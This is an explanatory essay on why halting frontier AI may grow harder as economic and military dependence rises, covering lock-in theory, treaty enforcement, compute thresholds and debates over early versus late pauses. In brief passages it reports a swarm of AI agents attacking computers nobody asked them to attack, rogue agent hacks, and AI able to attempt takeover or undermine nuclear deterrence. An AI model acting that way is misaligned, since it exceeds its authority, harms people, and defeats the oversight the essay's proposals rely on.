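# Why halting frontier AI becomes harder as economic and military dependence grows

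## What a halt would stop and what dependence means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Some researchers believe this work could end in disaster, even human extinction, and that governments may one day have to stop it. Others think a halt would be unnecessary or would do more harm than good. Either way, a halt would be disruptive, and more so the more money, work and military planning depend on AI when it begins.

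Training is the computation that produces a model or makes it more capable. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips on which AI runs), whereas a cluster of a few GPUs can run the finished model. Serving millions of customers takes many such clusters, but each can be placed almost anywhere, while a training run on 10,000 or more GPUs needs a site that is hard to hide. The distinction is not entirely sharp, because developers can get better answers from some models by letting them run for longer, and a model able to do AI research could speed up progress through inference alone.

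A halt is an enforced stop to the development of more capable frontier models. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. People who argue about "pausing AI" often have different measures in mind, and these vary considerably in how much they would cost and whom they would hurt.

### The kinds of halt

The mildest version is a training-only pause, which forbids training stronger models but lets existing ones keep running. Such a pause becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. In the estimates Barnett collects, the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a training run at a fixed limit could, after two years, match one that would originally have needed nine times as much computation. A broader halt therefore also restricts research into general AI capabilities, and Barnett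 thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need to do this. The most drastic version also restricts deployment, either by taking models out of service or by allowing only approved ones to run. Barnett's own plan is less drastic. It relies on compute thresholds (limits on the computation used to train one model) and would allow inference on today's models.

It also matters who imposes the halt. A company that stops voluntarily is a borderline case, since nobody enforces the decision and its competitors carry on. A government can bind every developer on its territory, but a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals. A treaty would bind those rivals too, but each party would have to make sure the others were not training models in secret.

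Timing also matters. In March 2023, more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree, Fortune (2023) reported. No leading lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and developers have since trained far stronger models.

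A fixed six-month stop has few defenders even among people who fear AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's review of a 2023 debate among forecasters and activists, the organisers could not find one participant to argue for it. Most people thought that labs needed more than six months of preparation before their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. Chips would also go on improving in the meantime, and developers might then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually. The debaters preferred other designs:

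- A "surgical" pause waits until just before dangerous systems arrive, when safety researchers have better models to study. It lasts a little less than the leader's margin over its rivals, so a two-year lead would buy a pause of just under two years.
- A "regulatory" pause lasts until an agency exists that can vet new models.
- A total stop has no planned end.

An early halt would come at about present capabilities, while a late halt would come when AI nears or passes human level or does most AI research itself. The surgical pause is a late halt by design. It depends on somebody recognising the right moment, and its supporters admitted that nobody may know when that is. Because capabilities keep advancing, an early halt in 2023 would have frozen much weaker models than one in December 2026. Those who favour stopping early argue that each year of waiting makes any halt less likely.

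### Four kinds of dependence

Dependence is the loss that a person, firm, army or state would suffer from losing AI, or further AI progress, given the substitutes available. Heavy use alone is a poor measure of dependence because it doesn't account for those substitutes. Two clinics may use the same program to write up consultations, but if one has kept its typists and the other has let them go, only the second is in trouble when the program disappears.

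Some of the loss from a halt would fall on existing commitments to data centres, chips and long contracts for power. The money already spent is gone whether or not a halt follows, so a halt would cost the owner of a data centre its future earnings, plus any bills still due. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, warns against calling such commitments "sunk costs" for a related reason. Past investments matter to present choices because they continue to yield benefits, and because an alternative may need large new investments before it works as well.

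If a halt shut down AI services in daily use, the loss would be immediate and practical, and it would fall on people who may have no stake in the industry. The military loss would depend on whether the halt was national or international, because military advantage is relative. An army that gives up an AI system loses little if its adversary gives up the same system, but perhaps a great deal if the adversary does not.

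The expectation of further progress is the least visible of the four kinds of dependence. Barnett points to current data-centre construction as investment that assumes capabilities will keep improving. People can depend on this progress without ever using a model, for instance through a pension fund that holds shares priced for it. This kind of dependence overlaps with committed money, but some committed money doesn't rely on further progress. A data centre that can cover its costs by serving existing models survives a training-only pause, while an identical one may not if its lenders counted on demand for much better models.

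A hospital that uses a model to draft notes and flag suspicious scans would lose only possible future improvements in a training-only pause. An investor who bought shares in a chip maker at a price that assumes ever larger training runs would lose money immediately, even before any chips fell idle. If the halt also covered deployment, the hospital would quickly have to find staff to do the work by hand, patients would wait, and the investor would lose still more. Six months without the service would be a serious problem for the hospital, whereas the investor might be little affected by a six-month training pause if other investors believed it would really end. The claim that "society depends on AI" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the halt covers and how long it lasts.

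### The Collingridge dilemma

Worry about acting too late is much older than frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known statement of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early on, people can still change a technology but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

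Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment, and used the term "control cost" for what it takes to remedy a mistaken decision. He studied cases including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, and identified long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and reliance on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology will be expensive to correct. The largest AI data centres fit that description fairly well, but the models do not, since a company can withdraw one from its website in an afternoon.

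Collingridge also described how entrenchment can reinforce itself. Electricity planners who fear a shortage forecast generous growth in demand and build for it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, so demand rises and the forecast appears correct. He called this the hedging circle. A similar loop could occur in AI, where companies build computing capacity ahead of demand and then have a strong incentive to find uses for it.

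Much of Collingridge's work is about keeping technologies correctable, for example by preferring options with low fixed costs and keeping alternatives available, and he did not conclude that control is hopeless. His dilemma also rests on assumptions that may fail. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) distinguishes three, about timing, knowledge and the power of the actors involved. The assumption about knowledge does not fit AI well, because warnings of severe harm have come well ahead of the harm itself. The early ignorance is therefore only partial, and people disagree about how likely the harm is.

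Late regulation has worked better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, treats the tension between knowledge and control as real but far from absolute. Regulators did clean up cars, though they began only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Advocates of control often lost at first and won later, as the damage grew and engineers showed that remedies were affordable. This is decent evidence that late action can work, but catching up counts as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Regulation has also had a harder time with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities than with identifiable pollutants, and general-purpose AI looks much more like the former.

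### Lock-in

Collingridge described a cost that rises with time, and economists explained more precisely why it might. Lock-in occurs when past choices have made the alternatives too costly to adopt. It usually comes from increasing returns, where each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more attractive. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Chance events can decide which one wins, the winner may not be the best, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not displace it.

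Pierson illustrates the logic with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of drawing red next rises from one half to two thirds, and after a second red it rises to three quarters. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, adding one more shifts the proportions by at most a tenth of a percentage point. The early draws therefore largely determine the final proportions, and nobody can predict how those draws will go.

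Arthur identified four mechanisms that produce this pattern:

- **Set-up costs:** when the fixed outlay is large, owners gain by spreading it over more output and sticking with what they have.
- **Learning:** makers and users get better at a technology by working with it.
- **Coordination:** each user gains when others adopt the same technology and when suppliers build infrastructure to match.
- **Adaptive expectations:** people back the option they expect to win, and their backing helps it to win.

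The economists Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that this does much damage. They argued that far-sighted investors will finance a better option if one exists, so avoidable mistakes should be rare. Pierson thinks this argument has some force in markets but much less in politics, where no one can patent a better institution, voters struggle to trace failures to their causes, politicians have short time horizons, and most rules favour the status quo. Groups that hold authority can also use it to rewrite the rules in their favour.

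The case of fossil fuels comes closest to linking the economics of dependence to its politics. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that industrial economies became stuck with fossil fuels through a "techno-institutional complex", in which technologies and the organisations around them developed together and became dependent on each other. Profitable firms reinvest in what they already do; companies' own cash financed nearly 90% of American business investment between 1952 and 1995. Universities train engineers in the dominant design. Trade associations and unions lobby for it, as cement, brick and rubber producers once lobbied for American roads. Governments add subsidies and standards, sometimes in the name of national security, and people form daily habits around the technology. Unruh regards this lock-in as persistent but not permanent.

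Parts of the pattern are already visible in AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, find it in costly, long-lived infrastructure and in education, industry standards and research priorities that settle on computation-heavy methods. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects workers, suppliers and firms that live off AI to form a political bloc to defend it. He thinks it equally plausible that people who lose jobs or autonomy to AI will form a bloc against it. This second possibility is a useful correction to theories of increasing returns, which cover a technology's adopters much more than the people it harms.

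The theory also needs to be applied with care because it was made for choices between rivals, such as petrol and electric cars, and a halt does not require anyone to switch. Under a training-only pause, users would keep the skills they have learned and the systems they have connected. The pause would upset expectations and leave developers with set-up costs that only growth could repay. A halt on deployment would run into all four of the theory's mechanisms. Society could therefore be thoroughly locked in to using AI and still be able, at least in principle, to stop training stronger models.

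None of these theories includes a measure of how much people will put up with. Political will is the readiness of those with power to accept the losses a halt would cause, and it may also rise as the danger becomes more visible and pressing to the public and to decision-makers. Collingridge's dilemma covers both trends, because a technology's problems become clearer over the same years in which it becomes entrenched. As AI advances, do the losses from a halt grow faster than the will to accept them?

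## The case that waiting makes a halt less likely

Those who favour an early halt answer yes, and they have a further worry. A government might one day be ready to accept almost any loss and find that it can no longer enforce a halt at all. Put together from several authors, their case runs roughly like this:

1. A halt takes time. Governments have to decide on one, agree on it with their rivals and find ways to check that everyone complies.
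2. As AI improves, carrying on becomes more profitable, and the companies that profit gain money and influence with which to oppose a halt.
3. Firms, households, public services and armies come to depend on AI, so a halt would hurt more people, and more visibly.
4. Enforcement gets harder, because chips spread, training needs fewer of them, and AI takes over research that used to require scarce human experts.
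5. Nobody can count on a warning that comes early enough, and raises political will far enough, to make up for all this.
6. Each year of waiting therefore lowers the chance that governments will manage a halt when they need one, and anyone who thinks they may need one should want it soon.

*Stop AI Now*, an essay from AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, explains why a halt would be slow. The American government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other countries, and then bring in the rest of the world. The United States could pause alone sooner, but only until its rivals caught up. The essay compares AI to a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see. Anyone who plans to brake at the last moment has to know where the cliff is, brake in time, and make sure that nobody has cut the brakes in the meantime. Miotti (2026), in *Governments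 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also urges governments to act now rather than wait for another alarming incident.

### Stopping at human level

In a July forum post, *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens (2026) adds to an earlier case by Katja Grace. Dickens thinks that pausing as soon as possible would be hard to achieve, and that it would be harder to pause once AI reaches human level, which Dickens defines as being able to do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. Some people prefer the later pause because they expect no catastrophic danger before then and want human-level AI to help with safety research.

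One reason is that AI that can do most jobs would be worth so much money that the temptation to continue would be intense, and the industry's lobbyists would fight hard against a pause. This description of one side's incentives is difficult to dispute, though people who lose their jobs to AI may form an opposing bloc.

Dickens also argues that an AI able to speed up safety research could speed up work on stronger AI too, and probably by more, because gains in capability are easy to measure and AI tends to be best at tasks with measurable results. Recent models have improved more at mathematics and coding than at writing or philosophy. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will struggle to catch those who break the rules.

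Evidence from inside the companies has since strengthened this argument. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, draws on a November report by the evaluation group METR about how far AI has automated research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jurkovic thinks the report is substantial evidence that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is less than two years away, and expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. The idea of a lone researcher training a frontier model in a garage is still an exaggeration, since even someone with brilliant ideas would need a great many chips.

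Dickens also doubts that a leading company would assess the risk rationally when deciding at the last minute whether to begin a voluntary surgical pause. Carrying on might kill everyone, but stopping would certainly wreck the company's profits, and a competitor might kill everyone anyway. The same pressure exists today, so the argument favours an early pause only to the extent that the stakes rise. It also applies less to a government-imposed halt, although officials who rely on developers for information could adopt some of their bias.

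Finally, cheap, fast, endlessly copyable labour would already have transformed society by the time of a late pause. Dickens thinks it risky to wait for that upheaval, which may leave the world unrecognisable, and then carry out a plan made before it. This is a good reason to distrust detailed plans for a late halt, but it is weak evidence about whether such a halt would be harder or easier, because an upheaval can also make politicians accept measures they would once have refused to discuss.

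Dickens concedes that waiting could build support for a halt, because the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. Unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the economic incentive to continue, and Dickens hopes it does. Dickens adds in a footnote that by the time governments have the support and laws they need to halt AI "as soon as possible", it may have reached human level anyway. If so, the practical choice is when to start working for a halt, since its supporters may have little control over when it begins.

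### How the option could close for technical reasons

Secret research would remain a problem even if every government wanted a halt. Barnett examines a range of such obstacles, along with political ones. Barnett's plan, which includes compute thresholds, follows a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Barnett identifies fifteen pathways, in four groups, that could put such an arrangement out of reach.

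The pathways concern hardware, the compute threshold, "catastrophically dangerous" models, or politics. A treaty of this kind works only if states can find the AI chips already sold, follow the new ones, and trust the devices that monitor them. The compute threshold can erode, for instance when researchers learn to train the same model with less computation or to spread one training run over many small sites (distributed training). Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do catastrophic harm itself, could substantially help to build such a model, or could be modified into either. A system that automates AI research could therefore qualify even if it seemed harmless in daily use.

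The table lists the pathways with Barnett's judgement of how hard each would be to reverse and which others it may directly cause.

| Group | Pathway | Reversal | May directly cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | States cannot track existing chips | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |
| Hardware | States cannot track new chips | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |
| Hardware | Cheats defeat the monitoring of chips | Possible | Development of a dangerous model; refusal of inspections |
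| Threshold | Distributed training | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |
| Threshold | Continued algorithmic progress | Almost impossible | Development of a dangerous model |
| Threshold | New methods, or gains from running models for longer | Almost impossible | Development of a dangerous model |
| Threshold | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Distributed training; algorithmic progress; new methods |
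| Models | Development of a dangerous model | Almost impossible | Release of dangerous or autonomous models |
| Models | Release of a dangerous model | Almost impossible | None |
| Models | Release of autonomous models | Almost impossible | None |
| Politics | Societal dependence and public support for AI | Difficult | None |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies | Possible | None |
| Politics | States refuse international inspections | Possible | Failed research restrictions; development of a dangerous model |
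| Politics | Lack of deterrence and enforcement | Possible | Failed research restrictions |
| Politics | Geopolitical changes | Difficult | Development of a dangerous model |

Barnett also records which pathways make others worse. Societal dependence worsens the effects of developing or releasing a dangerous model. Dependence and company influence worsen each other, and company influence makes matters worse when states refuse inspections. But dependence directly causes none of the other fourteen pathways, a surprisingly small role given its prominence in the case for stopping early. Barnett leaves open how public opinion will shift, since job losses and misuse could offset people's attachment to AI.

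All five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse are technical. Two consist of knowledge. Once researchers have published a way to train a model with a tenth of the computation, no law can make everyone forget it. The other three involve models that already exist. The parameters of the largest open-weight models (those that anyone can download) take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves copies on many chips. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Once such models exist, a halt would have to control inference as well as training, and inference is far easier to hide.

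Governments could therefore lose the ability to halt frontier AI while political support for a halt is growing. Suppose, for illustration, that obvious danger raises the chance that the major governments want a halt from 10% to 40%, while the chance that they could enforce one falls from 80% to 10%. The chance of a successful halt then drops from 8% to 4%.

Temporary political failures can also do permanent damage. Barnett thinks states that refuse inspections could change their minds, but a developer might train a dangerous model in the meantime. If Washington and Beijing resolved a quarrel after three years, a model trained in the second year would still exist.

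Technical failures can also raise the economic cost of a halt. If states stop trusting the monitors on AI chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would stop inference as well as training, so a pause meant to spare a hospital's note-taking software would shut it down.

Nobody knows how close any of this is. Barnett points to smuggled chips, published work on distributed training and companies racing to automate their own research, and warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Barnett recommends preparing early, at fairly low cost, without yet halting anything. Some present conditions would make a halt easier, since a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and most existing computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. There is also a precedent for inspections between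 rivals, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under the START nuclear treaties despite deep mistrust. The reversibility ratings are one researcher's judgements, from an institute that favours a halt. They come without probabilities or dates, so they are better evidence of how the option to halt could be lost than of when.

### The competitive ratchet

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives dependence a larger role and describes how competition could build it up without anyone deciding that it should. A freight company that lets AI plan its routes and set its prices will undercut one that keeps human planners, so the second company has to adopt AI too or lose its customers. Once AI runs both companies, business moves too fast for people to follow, and managers who insist on checking every decision slow their own firm down. Each company then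 needs still more AI to keep up with the other.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence on AI to begin with emails and office administration, then spread to whole departments and supply chains that no person could manage. Each step looks sensible at the time because it saves money or hours. Going back gets harder, partly because people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching off AI would be like switching off the power grid, because people's livelihoods would depend on it. Governments would face the same pressure in defence, where an army that gave up AI would be no match for one that kept it.

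The mechanism is plausible, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as a forecast and don't measure how far it has gone. It is a serious obstacle to taking AI out of service, or to one country halting alone, but a smaller obstacle to a common freeze on new models. A rule that binds all rivals removes the fear of retreating alone. If the rule paused only training, the freight companies would keep the systems they already use, and neither would have to worry that the other was about to get a better one.

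Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium, whether it starts immediately or when tests reveal a dangerous capability. They argue that armies want the capabilities that would trigger the second kind of moratorium, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They would rely instead on the threat that states will sabotage one another's most dangerous projects. If they are right about military rivalry, an early halt faces much the same problem as a late one.

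### Whether a costlier halt is a less likely one

On the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that a similar argument for pausing immediately listed ten qualitative reasons in one direction and none in the other, and did not try to estimate their size. Another, replying to a different appeal, doubted that the incentives to continue were growing on balance, since popular concern about wages was also growing, and thought it unclear how much the costs of a halt were rising. These are fair complaints about much of the writing on this side. Dickens mentions the public's dislike of AI and hopes it will be strong enough, but does not try to weigh it. Barnett notes that one obstacle worsens another but does not estimate by how much.

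As profits and dependence on AI grow, a halt would cause larger losses, but it would not necessarily become less likely, because people sometimes accept very large losses to escape a danger they believe in. If the loss from a halt doubled while the loss people would accept tripled, a halt would become more likely. Lobbying could make a halt less likely, because companies can use their wealth to weaken political will directly. But Barnett regards their influence as reversible, and an industry that fights too openly may provoke the opposition it fears.

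The argument about enforcement bears directly on how likely a halt is. It holds however frightened governments become, and it does not depend on measuring public opinion. Enforcement is also the part of the problem that governments can do most about in advance, for example by tracking chips, so the argument supports early preparation at least as well as it supports an early halt.

The rest of this case depends on the claim that no sufficient warning will come in time. The best argument for that claim is that a halt takes time to negotiate and enforce, and AI that automates its own development might leave less time than a treaty needs. But job losses, or accidents less serious than a near-catastrophe, could alarm voters well before superintelligence is close. Governments might then begin negotiating while they could still enforce an agreement.

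## The case that visible danger makes a later halt easier

Many people who think that governments may one day have to halt AI don't want them to do it yet. They expect the danger to become much easier to see as AI approaches human level. Politicians who dismiss warnings about hypothetical systems would then see real ones do alarming things, and a halt that hardly any legislator would have backed in 2023 could become politically difficult to oppose. A later halt would also give safety researchers extra time when they could use it best.

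This view holds that a late pause is both worth more than an early pause of the same length and easier to obtain. Its supporters often treat these two claims as one, but the first doesn't establish the second, since a pause could be most useful when it is hardest to obtain.

### When time is worth most

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, defended both claims in a July 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He began by asking what anyone would do during a pause. He expects progress to speed up greatly once AI can automate AI research. At about the same time, AI could become able to attempt a takeover or undermine nuclear deterrence. Having six months for safety work at that point, instead of two, could make an enormous difference. This is partly because, if a year's progress comes to fit into one month, a one-month pause holds back as much as a year-long pause would have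 earlier.

He also thinks the political momentum for strong measures would be much greater once governments had clear evidence of such spectacular capabilities.

Shulman also thinks an early pause could do harm, especially a voluntary one. The companies most worried about extinction would stop, and the least worried would gain influence. A country that paused alone would also fall behind its rivals, particularly under a pause like the one proposed in the 2023 open letter, which covered the training of large models but left everyone free to build chip factories and server farms. With a smaller lead, the leading company or country would have less time for caution later.

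Shulman thinks the best outcome would be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time when AI fully automates AI research. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety. He considers a close race between companies the worst case.

Shulman made an exception for a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers, which he called much more suitable. Krueger and Barnett want something close to that, so the worry about handing influence to the careless hardly applies to their proposals. His remaining objection is that an early pause would take a lot of political effort and do little for safety, so he would put it far down his list of requests to policymakers. He would rather see more work on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) and governments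 able to supervise the companies. He also praised President Biden's executive order, which made developers report the training of powerful new models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so measures that take less political effort have not been secure either.

Anthropic made a similar point about acting alone in June 2026, arguing that a pause by a single lab would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. In a comment that Zvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that the situation is now so dangerous that labs should stop whatever the others do, and that each lab that stops makes it easier for the next. Zvi was not yet ready to go that far. By September two leading labs had disclosed temporary training pauses, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses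 some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. That fits Irving's expectation, but Anthropic's pause lasted only several weeks, too short to test whether the least careful labs would have benefited.

### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on the claim that a late pause is worth more. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They are all going to die without a radical advance in medicine, and he expects superintelligence to deliver one, so delay costs lives too. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if AI could hold their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Suppose that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone with probability x, and that the only alternative is never to launch it. Launching then lengthens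 the average remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

In practice, developers could wait while safety work lowers the risk x. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, about one in forty (2.5%) of those who might have benefited die during each year of waiting. The best time to launch is when further safety work would no longer save more lives than are lost by waiting.

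Bostrom splits the wait into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build the system yet, and safety researchers work with weaker ones. In Phase 2, the system exists but its developers hold it back from wide use. He assumes a "safety windfall" at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then study the system itself and get help from it. In his model, safety work goes very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its old pace for several years before becoming very slow.

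A made-up example shows why these assumptions favour a short pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% when the system is ready, one year of work halves it to 10%, and a second year lowers it only to 9%. A person alive when the system is ready has an 80% chance of living to see a successful launch if it happens immediately, about 88% if it happens after a one-year pause, and about 87% after a two-year pause.

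In Bostrom's own, more elaborate scenarios, the best pause often lasts from a few months to a few years. In many of them, it would also be best to hurry through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch early if the tests keep going well and wait if they don't, rather than to set a fixed date.

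The restriction to living people matters a great deal, because anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer wait. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they lower the risk of extinction. The windfall is also an assumption. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks the world needs many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If he is right, a slowdown of a few months at the end would achieve little.

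Bostrom's pause also begins later than most proposed halts, when the dangerous system already exists and somebody has to keep it secure. He suggests that company leaders or policymakers may have more freedom to delay a launch than to slow the competitive rush before it. But he doesn't model the politics, and he says his results do not imply particular policies. On his assumptions, the results support the claim about the pause's value, but they don't show whether anyone would agree to it.

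Katja Grace, whose case for an early pause Dickens built on, objects to any plan that depends on stopping at a chosen moment, because stopping takes time and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. A commenter on LessWrong thought she was exaggerating the delay. If the US government became alarmed, the commenter argued, it could tell the big American labs to stop and work out the details later. That might get 80% of the way to a proper pause, although bringing in China would take longer. The argument seems plausible for a domestic pause. But such an order would probably follow a frightening event, and another commenter replied that by then it might be too late.

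### Models worth studying

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues more simply that a pause would be more valuable now than in 2023. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in September that a pause then made little sense because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them to learn about the dangers of later AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that developers spent the time on alignment.

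Amodei's proposal to "pace" AI would let training continue but make companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models. In November, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first. His company would also lose heavily from a halt.

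Amodei's argument nonetheless weakens the case for waiting longer. If slowing down was premature in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to study, that reason no longer applied by late 2026. Anyone who still prefers to wait must think the next few generations of models will be so much more useful that they justify the added danger.

Tom Davidson, who studies AI strategy, guessed in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that a pause would plausibly be ten times as beneficial once AI could help significantly with the problems the pause was meant to solve. If so, and leaving aside any disaster in the meantime, waiting is better unless it cuts the chance of getting a pause to less than a tenth of what it is now. Davidson calls his views very tentative.

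Another participant doubted that AI would help where people most needed it, because models that improve fastest where feedback is quick could lag badly in philosophy and long-term strategy. A late pause might then leave people with AI that speeds up other work but not the thinking they had paused to do. Davidson answered that philosophy, unlike much of science, needs no slow experiments, and that models had been fairly good at it so far.

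Grace replies that some models already seem dangerous to some degree when people say they aren't dangerous yet. She adds that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and that they are improving very fast. She thinks it will be very late to start work on a pause by the time everyone is confident of the danger. Waiting for better evidence therefore leaves less time to prepare a pause, even if the evidence arrives before a catastrophe.

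### Whether the danger will persuade anyone

Whether a late halt would be easier to obtain depends on why governments haven't halted AI already. Grace thinks a major obstacle is the sense that it can't be done. In her view, the public strongly dislikes AI but feels powerless because people have accepted the story that technological progress is unstoppable. She thinks they would become bolder if they saw their institutions stop something. A commenter on her essay disagreed, writing that the main obstacle is that few people believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and that this obstacle is weakening rapidly.

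The two diagnoses lead to opposite advice. If the problem is disbelief, waiting helps, because many doubters will come to believe in the danger as models become more capable. If the problem is a feeling of powerlessness, waiting makes it worse, because each year of unchecked progress looks like further proof that nobody can stop it. Both could be right about different people. Voters may feel helpless while many of the officials who would have to order a halt remain unconvinced.

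There is some evidence that visible danger changes minds quickly. Amodei says he came to favour a slowdown in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until the industry has shared safety standards. But both men already took the risks seriously, neither runs a government, and they came to favour a slowdown rather than a halt.

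As fear of AI grows, the perceived cost of a halt may grow too. In an older exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant expected each new model's dangers to win more support for a pause than the last model's had, so a later pause would last longer. Another replied that the next increase in scale might automate another 1% to 7% of a country's economy, and that even a month's delay would then look like a huge loss. Decision-makers act on the costs and benefits they perceive, and early in a boom they may not yet see how much they are giving up. The first participant answered that fear of harm usually influences policy more than lost growth does, as in the COVID lockdowns, and was more worried that governments would come to see powerful AI as integral to national security.

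The COVID-19 lockdowns show that governments will accept enormous losses at short notice. But people were already dying, and a country could close its schools without first checking that its rivals had closed theirs. Neither would be true of a halt meant to prevent a future catastrophe, unless smaller disasters came first.

Such disasters might also push people towards a remedy other than a halt. One reply to Shulman's argument was that accidents will build support for a pause mainly if people have already heard that a pause would prevent them. On this view, campaigners should start early even if the best time for a halt is late.

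### Using up the will to pause

Shulman's fear that an early pause could prevent a later one assumes that pausing uses up a limited willingness to pause. Davidson has compared that willingness to a limited number of chips. Grace sees it as more like a skill, because doing something once usually makes it much easier to do again. She would not want to try the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters.

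A company that pauses alone can use up its lead. If it is six months ahead of careless rivals and stops for two, it has four months left, and the practice it gains from pausing won't restore the other two. If every leading developer stops together, nobody's lead shrinks. One LessWrong commenter said they had never met anyone who thought an international pause was feasible but that the world could tolerate only a few months of one.

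Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and become less willing to pause when it would be useful. He adds that if governments ignore calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who made those calls can lose credibility. Davidson shares the first worry because he thinks a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing.

Readers of Grace's essay tested the idea against the pandemic. One doubted that it had made public attitudes any readier for another emergency. Another agreed that lockdowns became broadly unpopular after the first one, but pointed out that a pause in AI research would barely disturb most people's lives. A third replied that governments had at least learned how to produce vaccines quickly. If people resent restrictions because they disrupt daily life, a pause on training alone should lose much less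 public support than one that takes services away.

Nuclear testing is a closer parallel because it involved rival states. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958. Testing resumed in 1961, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The collapse of the first pause did not prevent a more durable agreement two years later, though one case is not enough to tell whether the collapse helped.

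A first pause could also serve as a signal. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing and responsible scaling, tentatively favours a ban with overwhelming public support, even if enforcement is weak at first, because it would show other countries that the government took the threat seriously. Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. He also welcomes the chance to practise on a small scale through an experiment in which Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to do AI research, though his group estimates that continuing this would delay the full automation of that research by only about two weeks.

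An early pause is therefore most likely to use up willingness to pause when one company or country undertakes it alone, with little visible result. A joint pause that visibly worked could increase that willingness. Some of the necessary skill can be developed without pausing. The commenter who blamed disbelief thought the best time to stop was more than a year away, but considered it urgent to plan how countries would verify that others had stopped. Davidson would choose an international pause in two years over one now. He still thinks a world about to pause today would be better than the actual one, and he supports efforts to bring a pause closer.

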